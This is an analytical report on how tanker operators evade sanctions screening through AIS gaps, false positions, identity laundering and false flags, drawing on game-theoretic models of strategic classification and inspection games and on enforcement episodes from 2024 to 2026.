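When boats posing as leisure craft headed directly for the port at moderate speeds, a check on how quickly they were getting closer caught 94% to 95% of the approaches. A check on speed alone caught 12%. Raising an alarm when either check was triggered would also have flagged 4.9% of ordinary vessels overall and 12.3% of real leisure craft, which could mean many false alarms at a busy port.

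Of all the tests, this one came closest to having an adaptive adversary, because Reifschneider also simulated attackers who knew about the closing-speed check and took indirect routes to avoid it. Some got past both checks, but their approach took longer, which could give other defences more time to detect them. Even when the checks didn't catch the boat, they made it harder for an evader to manipulate the detector's input.

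Reifschneider chose the indirect routes in advance, so the simulated attackers couldn't learn from a failed attempt and try something else, the way a smuggler can after losing a ship to a new check.

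## Game models of screening against people who adapt

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It suits screening because it allows for adversaries who adapt, which the controlled tests mostly lacked. Researchers developed the models below with loan applicants, spammers, parking offenders and nuclear inspectors in mind, so some of their assumptions fit tankers badly.

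### The screener moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players, a screener and a party who wants to be cleared:

1. The screener publishes a rule, f, which gives +1 (cleared) or −1 (flagged) to any set of features.
2. The party has true features x but can present different ones, y. Changing x into y costs c(x, y), and leaving x alone costs nothing.
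3. The screener sees y and applies the rule. The decision is correct if it matches what the party deserved on its true features.

The party picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). If the rule would flag its true features, presenting them yields −1, while changing them enough to pass yields 1 − c. Changing them is therefore better only if c is less than 2. A party whose true features would pass has no reason to change them.

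The 2 is the difference in value between the two outcomes. If being cleared is worth $200,000 more to a ship operator than being flagged, the operator will pay up to $200,000 to be cleared.

How useful a feature is to a screener depends on how hard it is to manipulate. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Other features are hard to change because the offence depends on them. A spammer who is spreading malware can't remove the link to it without defeating the purpose of the message. Similarly, a smuggler can repaint a tanker but still has to load the oil somewhere.

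### Why the type of cost matters

The screener's problem is easiest when costs are "separable", which means that they have this form:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and a party pays the difference between the price of the features it presents and the price of those it has. For example, a party with 50 books that wants to present 100 pays for 50 more, while throwing books away is free.

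With costs like these, everyone who manipulates can aim for the same lowest-cost set of features that the rule accepts. The screener therefore loses nothing by replacing a complicated rule with a single cost threshold. Anyone less than 2 below the threshold will manipulate their features to reach it, so the screener sets it 2 higher than it would if nobody manipulated. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm finds the best threshold by testing the possible ones on labelled examples. On spam from a Brazilian social network, it outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little manipulation and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

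Ship operators have several ways to pass screening, such as falsifying a position or laundering an identity, and will choose the cheapest. Hardt and colleagues' method can handle this, but its computing time rises steeply with the number of ways to pass. With 1,000 labelled examples and three ways to pass, it must compare around a billion combinations of thresholds.

For general costs, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which would make a huge class of apparently hard problems easy. The result holds even if the screener knows the right answer for every member of the population.

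This is a worst-case result, however, so a screener may still find a good rule for a particular fleet. The proof also treats each change as equally hard to make or reverse, whereas a crew can create an AIS gap by flipping a switch but has to work to hide one.

### A worked example with AIS gaps

The numbers in this example are invented. Three operators each need to hide their ship's position for 36 hours to transfer sanctioned oil, and clearance is worth $200,000 to each. The screener flags any ship whose longest AIS gap exceeds a limit. An operator can shorten the visible gap by broadcasting false positions for some of the 36 hours. This costs operator A $2,000 an hour, operator B $7,000 and operator C $10,000.

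| Limit on gaps | Hours to fill | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 | $24,000, passes | $84,000, passes | $120,000, passes |
| 12 hours | 24 | $48,000, passes | $168,000, passes | $240,000, flagged |
| 6 hours | 30 | $60,000, passes | $210,000, flagged | $300,000, flagged |

The false track eventually costs C and B more than clearance is worth to them. In the model, they then leave the gap visible and accept the flag, although a real operator might give up the transfer instead. No limit stops A, who could fill all 36 hours with a false track for $72,000.

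Lowering the limit also affects lawful ships. Suppose the screener also checks 1,000 lawful ships with tracking gaps caused by faulty equipment or poor satellite coverage. Ten ships have a longest gap of 30 hours, 30 ships have one of 20 hours, 110 ships have one of ten hours, and the rest have only gaps under six hours. A lawful owner can use a second tracking device to account for missing hours, at a cost of $1,000 per missing hour.

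| Limit on gaps | Evaders flagged | Lawful ships over the limit | Average cost of compliance per lawful ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 of 3 | 10 | $60 |
| 12 hours | 1 of 3 | 40 | $420 |
| 6 hours | 2 of 3 | 150 | $1,100 |

Lowering the limit from 12 hours to six catches one more evader and puts another 110 lawful ships over it. The last column shows the average amount that deserving parties would have to spend to be sure of passing. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a screener who becomes more accurate by guarding against manipulation always increases this burden.

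The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues use US credit scores to illustrate how the burden can be heavier for disadvantaged groups, and how a stricter rule widens the difference. In shipping, owners of older vessels or of vessels on routes with patchy coverage might bear the most. Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold between the one set without regard to manipulation and the one that is most accurate against it.

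The screener could instead keep the 24-hour limit and add a signal that is more expensive to fake, by comparing reported positions with satellite images. An operator who broadcasts a false position would then need a real ship there, at a cost of $180,000. A's total would rise to $204,000, so evasion would no longer be worthwhile even for A. The number of lawful ships over the gap limit would stay at ten, but the image check would also flag some ships whose reported positions are wrong because of regional GPS interference.

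This works only if the new signal is expensive for the operators who matter. A network with dozens of tankers, like the Protean Fleet, might provide a stand-in for $50,000, and A would then pass at a cost of $74,000. Operators can also switch methods, so an expensive signal raises the cost of evasion only to the price of the next cheapest method. If a laundered identity costs $3 million and lasts 30 voyages, it costs $100,000 a voyage and may let the ship leave its signal on throughout. All three operators could then afford to evade both checks.

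### Unknown costs and false data

To choose a limit, the screener in this example has to know what false positions cost. At $7,000 an hour, $200,000 buys B about 28.6 hours, so any limit below 7.4 hours will expose a 36-hour gap. If B's cost falls to $5,000 an hour, the same money buys 40 hours, which is longer than the gap, so no limit will work.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a screener who knows neither the parties' true features nor how hard it is for each party to disguise them. Parties arrive one at a time, and disguise is harder for some than for others. Only the bad actors disguise themselves. The screener sees what each party presents, makes a decision, learns the right answer and adjusts the rule. Over time, the screener's average loss comes close to that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, taking into account how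 evaders would have responded to that rule.

The guarantee holds only if costs rise faster than the size of the change, for example by quadrupling when the change doubles. The constant hourly cost in the example doesn't meet this condition. Identity laundering doesn't either, since most of its cost probably comes before the first voyage.

How much the screener can see also matters. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) compares four cases, from a screener who sees the true features before choosing a rule to one who sees neither the true nor the presented features. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules is perfect. Without manipulation, a screener can follow the majority of the remaining rules, discard those that were wrong after each decision, and find the perfect rule after at most about ten mistakes.

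A modified version works almost as well if the screener sees the true features first and each party can change them only by a limited distance. If parties can manipulate their features in less regular ways, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules, even when the screener sees both the true and the presented features. Sanctions screeners are usually in a worse position because they see only what the ship presents.

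The cost of manipulation may also depend on the screener's past decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models this possibility and cites evidence that lax oversight can lower that cost. A tanker operator whose false track works once may find the next one easier to produce.

### Learning over many rounds

Repeated screening gives the screener more data, but evaders choose those data in response to the current rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that the unmodified majority method can then make a mistake in every round. It gives a version that accounts for manipulation, but the worst-case number of mistakes for this version grows with the number of alternative sets of features a party can reach.

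A screener can also make correct decisions while everyone continues to falsify data. In *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier algorithm could make a limited number of mistakes and still allow manipulation to continue indefinitely. Their own algorithms limit both mistakes and manipulation under certain conditions, but the screener has to know the cost of manipulation.

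In these models, each party responds only to the current rule. A smuggler who returns every month can also learn from past checks. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, include this kind of learning in a model of vendors who sell fish illegally. If a vendor hides the fish, the expected profit is:

value of the sale − fine × chance of a visit × chance that hiding fails − cost of hiding

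Each inspection discourages sales by making the vendor expect more inspections. But it also shows the vendor where inspectors don't look, so hiding is more likely to succeed next time. More frequent inspections can therefore backfire for a while.

### Why random checks can work better

Inspection games model an inspector who can't check everything. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If the inspector always checks, the other side complies and the checks seem wasted, but if the inspector then stops, breaking the rules becomes worthwhile again. In the stable outcome, both sides act at random, each with probabilities that the other can't exploit.

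von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out the probabilities for an inspector with a limited number of checks. Take a smuggler who makes two voyages and wants to carry sanctioned oil on one of them, while a port can board the ship only once. The smuggler gains 1 if the oil gets through and loses 1 if the port finds it.

If the port always boards on the first voyage, the smuggler waits for the second and gains 1 every time. Suppose instead that the port boards on the first voyage with a probability of one-third, and otherwise boards on the second:

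- Oil on the first voyage gets through two times in three, so the average gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
- A smuggler who waits carries oil on the second voyage only if the port has already boarded, which happens one time in three. The average gain is again 1/3.

Randomising cuts the smuggler's gain by two-thirds without any extra inspections. The port can announce the probabilities, as long as it doesn't reveal the result of each draw in advance. In von Stengel's version with an announced schedule, the inspected party obeys the law while any inspections remain.

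The smuggler benefits from knowing whether the port has used its one inspection, but can't tell whether a satellite has taken an image. If the smuggler also can't predict which of the two voyages the satellite will cover, and each is equally likely, the smuggler's average gain falls from 1/3 to zero.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested random checks in a field experiment in Chile, where selling hake is illegal each September. The government inspected some groups of markets on a regular schedule and others on changing days. Mystery shoppers tried to buy the fish. Regular inspections reduced the share of stalls offering hake by 6.0 percentage points compared with uninspected markets, a drop that could be due to chance. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19.2 points. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

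The experiment is good evidence that predictability matters, though fish vendors who face a $200 fine are very different from tanker owners. The evidence that frequent inspections backfire is weaker. Sales fell by 7.0 points with frequent visits and 16.2 points with less frequent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an inspector who can't make enough visits to deter sales in two markets does better in the long run by concentrating on one than by checking at random.

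Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, prove that finding the best way to divide a few inspectors among many sites is NP-hard. But a simple method that repeatedly picks the most valuable next step achieves at least half the best possible result. With one extra inspector, this method does at least as well as the best plan for the original number, so hiring another inspector may be more useful than perfecting the schedule.

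### When secrecy helps

Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a screening rule secret may not prevent manipulation, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect of secrecy with the "price of opacity", the screener's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

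Suppose the secret limit on AIS gaps is 12 hours but everyone believes it is 15. An evader who shortens a gap to 14 hours gets flagged, which is good for the screener, but so does a lawful owner who accounts for enough missing hours to bring a gap down to 14. Ghalme and colleagues show that even a small error in people's guesses can affect many cases, because people move to just inside where they think the limit is.

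Keeping a screening rule secret helps when most of those who misjudge it are evaders, and hurts when many are honest parties who would have met the standard if they had known it. In an experiment with loan data, secrecy especially harmed applicants with few social connections, who had less information to work out the rule with.

Secrecy can also make evaders harder to predict. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. They find that in some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the screener's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, the screener makes ten times as many mistakes. The effect on an ordinary fleet could be much smaller.

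Ahmadi and colleagues similarly conclude that a screener who picks a rule at random does better when people see which rule was drawn before they respond, whereas the port in the inspection game has to hide the draw. A likely reason is that honest people also have to adapt to a classification rule, so knowing it helps them pass. In the inspection game, only a violator gains from knowing when the inspector will come. For ships, this suggests publishing what lawful owners need to document and keeping secret which voyages will get extra scrutiny.

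### How well the assumptions fit shipping

Evaders know part of the screening rule. The US advisories are public, but screening companies don't usually publish their thresholds or scoring formulas. Operators can learn more from which ships get flagged, although they may not learn why a ship was refused. They may also misjudge the risk. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, show that a screener who expects perfectly rational evaders may reject honest parties to guard against manipulation that never happens, or miss people who manipulate more than a rational evader would.

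The assumption that the screener learns the right answer fits much less well. Dong, Ahmadi, Shen and their colleagues all rely on it. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, but a bank that finances a cargo of disguised Iranian oil may get its money back and never hear of a problem. If the bank's software then records the voyage as lawful, it will learn to clear voyages that use the same methods of evasion. Inspection games avoid this difficulty, since von Stengel's inspector doesn't need to know about past violations that went undetected. But they assume that an inspection always detects a violation, and a satellite image of a ship with a laundered identity would not always reveal one.

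Most of the models also have only one screener. Suppose three banks each catch 80% of evasive ships and make their mistakes independently. An operator who must pass all three succeeds 0.8% of the time, but an operator who needs to pass only one succeeds 49% of the time. If the banks all buy the same screening data and make identical mistakes, the operator succeeds 20% of the time in both cases. Strict screening by one bank may therefore achieve little if operators can go to another.

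The order of the checks matters too. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) shows that passing several tests in turn can take less effort than passing them all at once, because a party can change its features between tests (a "zig-zag" strategy). A tanker operator might show an insurer one track in January and a port a different set of papers in March. If the insurer and the port compared their records, the operator would need one account that satisfied both.

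### Predictions that could fail

The models make several predictions about shipping that researchers could check:

- **Operators stop just short of published limits.** Since OFAC's April 2025 warning about three flag changes in a year, the number of suspect tankers with three or more should have fallen relative to the number with two. If it did not, operators were probably not responding to the published figure.
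- **Blocking one method increases the use of another.** As more screeners look for AIS gaps, suspect tankers should have fewer gaps and more false positions or false identities. A lasting fall in gaps without an increase in other methods would count against this, although undetected identity laundering could hide the increase.
- **Large networks use the more expensive methods.** If owners of a single ship use stand-ins just as often as networks with many tankers, differences in cost explain less than the models suggest.
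- **Higher profits make expensive evasion worthwhile.** When sanctioned oil becomes more profitable to carry, operators should start to use methods that previously cost too much. If their methods stay the same through several large swings in profit, the comparison of cost with gain is a poor guide to their behaviour.
- **Random inspections deter more than predictable ones.** If a port switches from fixed to random inspections without increasing their number, fewer ships should arrive with sanctioned cargo. The prediction fails if independent checks of the ships that the port did not inspect find as many violations as before.

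## What evaders did when enforcement changed

Governments have changed how they enforce shipping sanctions several times since 2017. Each change is a rough natural experiment because it alters the risks for some operators, and researchers can then observe how those operators respond. But oil prices, wars and other countries' rules often change in the same months, and any of these could also explain their response.

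Most of the counts below come from Windward, Lloyd's List Intelligence, S&P Global and Starboard Maritime Intelligence, companies that sell ship tracking or screening. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, sells neither but favours tighter sanctions on Russia.

### Old tactics stayed in use

The dated cases only partly fit the usual account, in which operators first switched off AIS, then turned to false positions and borrowed identities once screeners began to look for gaps. A convenient dividing line is May 2020, when the US issued an advisory telling insurers to look into long gaps.

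| Tactic | Early published case | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity laundering | Xin Sheng Hai, December 2017 | Kingsway, until May 2021 |
| Going dark | Kingsway and Twins Bull, January 2018 | Bella 1, December 2025 |
| AIS handshake | Monoceros, December 2022 | Tankers near the British Isles, September 2026 |
| Identity of a scrapped ship | A ship off Malaysia, April 2023 | The false Valentine, May 2025 |
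| False position | Blazers, September 2023 | Pirop, August 2026 |

These are early published cases, and operators may have used any of the tactics before then. Even so, identity laundering was under way more than two years before the 2020 advisory, so the advisory can't have caused it. The Kingsway's operators were reacting to a UN listing of that particular ship, and they took it off AIS within weeks.

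Falsified positions fit the usual account better, since the published cases are all later than 2020. MarineLink's *Dark Tanker Fleet Activity Morphs* reports that Windward first noticed liquefied gas carriers falsifying their positions in the third quarter of 2024. This suggests that the practice was spreading to new kinds of ship, but analysts also had more satellite images by then and may have found more cases because they were looking harder.

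Operators kept going dark after they learned to send false positions, because they can combine the two tactics and had no reason to give up either. A ship can claim only one flag at a time, however, so a new flag has to replace the old one, which makes flags the best place to look for one tactic replacing another. The evidence on whether false positions replaced going dark is poor, because none of the fleet-wide studies tracks both in the same ships from year to year.

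### The Greek navy clears an anchorage

In 2024 the Greek navy acted against ship-to-ship transfers near Kalamata, in southern Greece. Transfers there in the third quarter were 93% below the 2023 monthly average, according to Windward figures published in MarineLink. Windward thought the navy was probably the reason. In the same quarter, Windward recorded seven transfers near the islands of Lesbos and Chios, the first in that area since April 2022.

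Some of the trade had evidently moved across the Aegean, but the seven transfers there may be only a small part of what Kalamata lost. Much more may have moved to the Black Sea, where transfers rose by 340% from the previous quarter. But transfers there were still 75% lower than a year earlier, and Windward warned that GPS jamming might have distorted the count.

Operators can also move a very short distance. Malaysia regulates transfers inside its port limits, and shadow-fleet tankers make theirs just outside them. *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (FleetLeaks, 2026, reposted from the trade newspaper Lloyd's List) quotes Malaysia's transport minister, Anthony Loke, as saying in 2026 that the country "cannot enforce beyond our jurisdiction".

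### From lax registries to false flags

A sanctioned tanker often has to find a new flag quickly. CREA found 134 ships that changed registry within three months after the EU, the US or the UK sanctioned them, according to Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*.

In 2025 shadow-fleet ships had fewer registries to move to. From May, Panama cut the number on its register by nearly two-thirds, according to The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched* (2026). The Comoros and Gambia accepted these ships in the first half of the year. That summer, European sanctions hit the company that managed their registrations, and both then accepted fewer.

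Many operators responded by claiming flags they had no right to. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) counted 90 ships under false flags in September 2025, six times as many as in December 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, falsely flagged ships carried 13% of the Russian oil that the shadow fleet moved. The most common false flag was that of Malawi, a landlocked country with no ship registry.

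After governments closed off some lax but genuine registries, operators moved to fake ones, which left them in a weaker position. CREA points out that a false flag voids a ship's insurance. It also leaves the ship open to boarding as a stateless vessel under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

### Two rounds of boardings

Navies began to use that power in earnest in the winter of 2025–26. US forces seized the Skipper on 10 December. At least 26 ships switched to the Russian flag between the start of December and mid-January, most of them after the seizure, according to Starboard data in Bloomberg's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026). The Bella 1 obtained its Russian papers during a chase.

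French forces seized another tanker, the Grinch, in the Mediterranean on 22 January. In February, Schuler (2026) reported in gCaptain that Windward had counted nine interdictions in just over eight weeks. Windward also said nearly 70 tankers had begun broadcasting Russia's flag since May 2025, and it expected at least 120 more to do so in the coming months.

The rest of the shadow fleet was slow to move to the Russian flag. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, an analysis by the London think tank RUSI, reports that the pace of reflagging fell steadily after January and raises the possibility that Russia had little interest in taking in the whole fleet.

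The second round began on 14 June 2026, when Royal Marines and officers of Britain's National Crime Agency seized the Smyrtos, a tanker that had claimed the flag of Cameroon, in the English Channel. Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) reports that the British authorities had determined that the ship lacked a legitimate flag, and that prosecutors later charged its captain with breaching British sanctions. The Maritime Executive's *Italian Forces Board Falsely-Flagged Shadow Fleet Tanker* reports that Italian forces later boarded the falsely flagged Toa Payoh as part of a European naval task force.

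Reflagging then picked up again. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 86 ships linked to the shadow fleet that moved to the Russian flag between the start of July and early October. Windward's figure for the third quarter is 84 tankers, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Windward Intelligence Report* (2026).

| Period | Ships moving to the Russian flag | Approximate monthly pace | Counted by |
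|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 2025 | 14 | 3 | Starboard |
| November 2025 | 6 | 6 | Starboard |
| 1 December 2025 to mid-January 2026 | At least 26 | 18 | Starboard |
| July to early October 2026 | 86 | 27 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |

CREA's count of 107 reflagged tankers, reported by The Insider, covers January 2025 to June 2026. It ends just as the Lloyd's List Intelligence count begins, so the two add up to nearly 200 ships if few of them switched twice and both organisations used similar definitions. CREA's total also supports RUSI's account of a lull. If nearly 70 tankers had switched by early February, no more than about 40 switched from then to the end of June, or fewer than ten a month.

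### What else could explain the reflagging

The main alternative explanation to the boardings is the registries' own clampdown. Lin (2026) reported for S&P Global that operators in some non-G7 countries had pulled back from carrying Russian crude as certain registries became stricter. Russian companies' tankers took over some of the work, and their loadings from Russian ports rose to 18.7 million barrels in June. CREA's analysts add that registries may have become more cautious after a drone hit the gas carrier Arctic Metagaz in the spring and left it drifting in the Mediterranean.

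This explains why operators had few other flags to choose from, but not the timing. The clampdown started in May 2025 and continued for more than a year, while the reflagging came in two bursts, each within weeks of a prominent seizure. Probably both the clampdown and the seizures mattered, because the registries took away the lax flags and the navies made false ones dangerous, leaving operators with Russia's own flag.

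Fear of drones does not explain the reflagging well, because Ukraine's campaign against the fleet began in early July 2026, after the first burst of reflagging was over. A Russian flag also does not deter Ukrainian forces. On 12 September they released footage of a strike on the Russian-flagged tanker Armada Leader, according to FleetLeaks' *Ukrainian Drone Evades Russian Fire, Strikes Sanctioned Oil* (2026).

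### False flags fell in one trade and rose worldwide

Windward found no Russian oil loaded onto falsely flagged tankers from July to September 2026, according to *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), FleetLeaks' repost of the company's analysis. Windward concluded that Russia had stopped using them. But in its third-quarter report, Windward reported 39% more falsely flagged ships than in January.

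The two findings are compatible because they cover different ships. *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (The Maritime Executive, August 2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below, and *September 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) gives those in CREA's row.

| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All ships that the IMO lists as falsely flagged | 470, end of 2025 | 580, August 2026 |
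| Tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry (Windward) | 290, first quarter of 2026 | 275, second quarter of 2026 |
| Shadow vessels in the Russian trade under false flags (CREA) | 120, end of September 2025 | 48, end of September 2026 |
| Russian oil cargoes loaded on falsely flagged tankers (Windward) | Not given | None, July to September 2026 |

Most of the remaining tankers with false flags seem to serve Iran. Windward counts about 430 tankers in the Iranian trade and says 62% of them, or about 267, are falsely flagged. That is close to its worldwide total of 275 tankers using fraudulent registries. The definitions may not match exactly, since a ship can also make a false claim to a genuine registry, but the totals are close enough that probably only a few of these tankers serve Russia.

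The Iranian trade is therefore a rough comparison group. If something that affected every tanker, such as registries exposing fraud, had caused the decline, the use of false flags should have fallen there too, but the decline was in the trade that European navies had been targeting. The comparison is weakened because Russia was willing to put these tankers on its own register, and operators in the Iranian trade may not have had a similar offer.

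According to CREA, falsely flagged ships still made 2% of the shadow fleet's deliveries of Russian oil in September 2026, though Windward saw no falsely flagged ships loading that month. Ship-to-ship transfers might explain the difference, because a tanker that takes on Russian oil at sea can deliver it without having loaded at a Russian terminal. Windward reports that 33 of September's cargoes went through at least one transfer.

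CREA's two reports also give different numbers of falsely flagged ships for September 2025, 90 in the earlier report and 120 in the later one. Registries may have exposed more of them between the two reports. The number fell by almost half in a year if the starting count was 90, and by 60% if it was 120.

The decline looks less dramatic as a share of the fleet. Tankers with no valid flag made up no more than 5% of the ships carrying Russian oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), a repost from the Russian news site EADaily.

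### Around Scotland and through the Channel

Some ships avoided the navies by taking another route. According to EADaily's summary of Windward's findings, sanctioned ships from Russia's Baltic ports passed north of Britain or took the Northern Sea Route along Russia's Arctic coast. Unsanctioned ships and those that had switched to the Russian flag kept using the English Channel, sometimes escorted by Russian ships. The Arctic traffic may be partly seasonal, because there is least ice in late summer.

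Tankers with a valid flag went through the Channel, while others avoided it. This suggests that operators understood the legal basis for the boardings and trusted it to hold, since a general fear of the Channel would have kept all of them away. Eleven tankers with a combined capacity of about 10 million barrels passed through the Channel on 19 and 20 September, according to the Robert Lansing Institute.

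Other crews used disguise. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026), a repost from The i Paper, describes a tanker that drifts close to a fishing vessel and swaps AIS identities with it before they part. The Protean Fleet used its handshakes to hide oil transfers from analysts, whereas the stated aim here is to avoid seizure by navies. The method should work less well against navies, since the crew of a patrol aircraft can tell a tanker from a fishing boat.

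### The Pirop appears in two places

On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop was broadcasting two positions about 800 km apart, one near the Bosporus and the other along the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case in October, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reposts the South Korean newspaper Chosun's account of that report.

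An investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea sending false positions, h.ua reports. Six of them appeared in two places at once. All the false positions froze at 08:13 UTC, and each ship repeated exactly the same coordinates, although a real ship moves slightly even at anchor. Olly Ballinger, one of the investigators, took this as a sign of a coordinated scheme.

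The double positions seem to be a side effect of enforcement. Turkey had begun to require ships to transmit their position while passing through the Bosporus. Some tankers complied by briefly sending their true position while continuing the false broadcast, which made the spoofing much easier to see.

There is little published evidence of a general rise in spoofing. The investigation identified a group of ships, but the news accounts give no comparable count for earlier months. Some accounts, including FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), a repost from the Italian site Blueconomy, nevertheless present the case as part of such a rise. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence made the narrower claim that the behaviour was new among sanctioned tankers working in the Black Sea.

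### Hiding from drones or from sanctions?

Ukrainian drones attacked a dozen shadow-fleet tankers in two days in early July, according to Ukraine's military (Reuters, *Ukraine Steps Up Strikes on Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tankers*, 2026). The tankers had been taking fuel to occupied Crimea. Ukraine later claimed to have attacked more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Windward counted far fewer attacks in the Black Sea, about 86 in the third quarter, but that was four times as many as in the previous quarter.

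Several facts suggest that the tankers broadcast false positions mainly to avoid drone attacks. They were in the Black Sea, within reach of Ukrainian forces, and the Pirop's double broadcast came less than two months after the campaign began. Most of the tankers had nets or metal frames to stop drones. They were already under sanctions and nearly all flew the Russian flag, so a false position could not have got them past even a simple list match. RFE/RL's *Танкеры "теневого флота" научились подделывать данные геолокации* gives possible attacks as the only motive.

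Sanctions may still have played a part. A sanctioned tanker's customers can have reasons to hide a cargo's origin, and Diakun linked the behaviour to EU pressure as well as Ukrainian strikes. Following the same ships out of the war zone could help separate the motives. Crews that feared drones would likely report true positions again once they were safe, while crews hiding a cargo's origin would likely keep up the deception until they had unloaded it.

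Shipowners with no connection to Russia have also hidden their ships' positions for safety. Blueconomy reported that in March 2026 the Greek owner George Prokopiou sent at least five tankers through the Strait of Hormuz with AIS off while Iran was threatening ships there. A screener who counts every hidden position as sanctions evasion will overcount evasion during wars.

### Did the boardings work?

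The histories of individual ships are better evidence than the totals that evaders switched tactics, because they follow the same ships from one tactic to the next. Of the 107 tankers in CREA's count, 93 were already under sanctions when they took the Russian flag. More than half of those 93, or at least 47, had sailed under a false flag after being sanctioned and before taking the Russian flag.

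Russia also kept exporting oil. Windward estimates that it shipped about 3.7 million barrels of crude a day in September, roughly as much as in August. Wickenden reports that crude export volumes fell 11% that month, but also notes that Ukrainian drones had struck the port of Ust-Luga, which would be enough to explain a fall even if the boardings had no effect. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), a repost from Geopolitical Monitor, argues that each round of Western pressure has changed how the fleet operates, but none has removed it from the oil trade.

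The boardings seem to have made sailing under a false flag too risky to continue. Falsely flagged ships carried 13% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025 and 2% in September 2026. Their operators moved to a register that even Russian owners had avoided because it cost more, according to EADaily. Screeners can now recognise these ships without an investigation, and a coastal state that suffers an oil spill at least knows which government is responsible for the ship.

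Which view is right depends on the aim of enforcement. The boardings have done little so far to stop the oil, but they did make the fleet easier to identify, since Russian-flagged tankers carried 36% of the shadow fleet's deliveries in September. Being identified may no longer matter much to these operators, though. By Windward's count, ships already on sanctions lists carried 55% of all Russian oil that month. Checking ships against those lists would have flagged more than half of the trade, but buyers took the oil anyway. The operators still needed protection from boarding, and a valid flag gave them that.

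The deterrence argument also depends on the higher costs being large enough to matter, and there is little evidence that they are. Russia's main crude was selling for about $110 a barrel in mid-September, according to the Robert Lansing Institute, which would make an average cargo on the 11 tankers in the Channel worth about $100 million. At that price, operators could absorb a lot of registration fees and extra fuel. A large fall in the oil price would be a better test, because some of the reflagged ships should then leave the trade if the new costs matter.

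Some operators have still not found a flag. On 1 December 2026, Spanish forces boarded the tanker Soufia 1 about 129 km south of Oman. FleetLeaks' *European Force Boards Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker Off Oman* (2026) calls this the first European operation of its kind in the Middle East. The ship had no valid flag and no cargo, and had been sailing around the Arabian Sea for more than a month. It may have been waiting for orders or become too risky to hire.

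## What missed cases cost, and what enforcement records show

When screening clears a tanker that is evading sanctions, the harm falls on several parties. The bank or insurer that cleared it may have to pay a penalty. The government that imposed the sanctions is harmed if the oil money reaches those it sanctioned. A coastal state with no part in the trade may have to clean up a spill. The bank or insurer decides how suspicious a ship must look before the software flags it, but bears only some of the harm when a ship is missed.

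### Penalties for firms

Under US civil rules, a firm can be liable for dealing with a sanctioned party even if it didn't know and had no reason to know. Britain adopted a similar rule for civil sanctions penalties in June 2022. How careful the firm was affects the size of the penalty, but not whether it broke the rules. For most US sanctions on Iran and Russia, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. A bank that financed a $100 million cargo could owe up to $200 million.

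Penalties for failures of screening software have been far smaller. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2019), Apple agreed to pay $466,912 for dealing with SIS, a Slovenian company that sold apps through the App Store. OFAC had added SIS to its list of drug-trafficking targets in February 2015, and Apple checked its developers against the updated list the same day. OFAC says the software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The letters "d.o.o." only mark a limited company, like "Ltd" in English.

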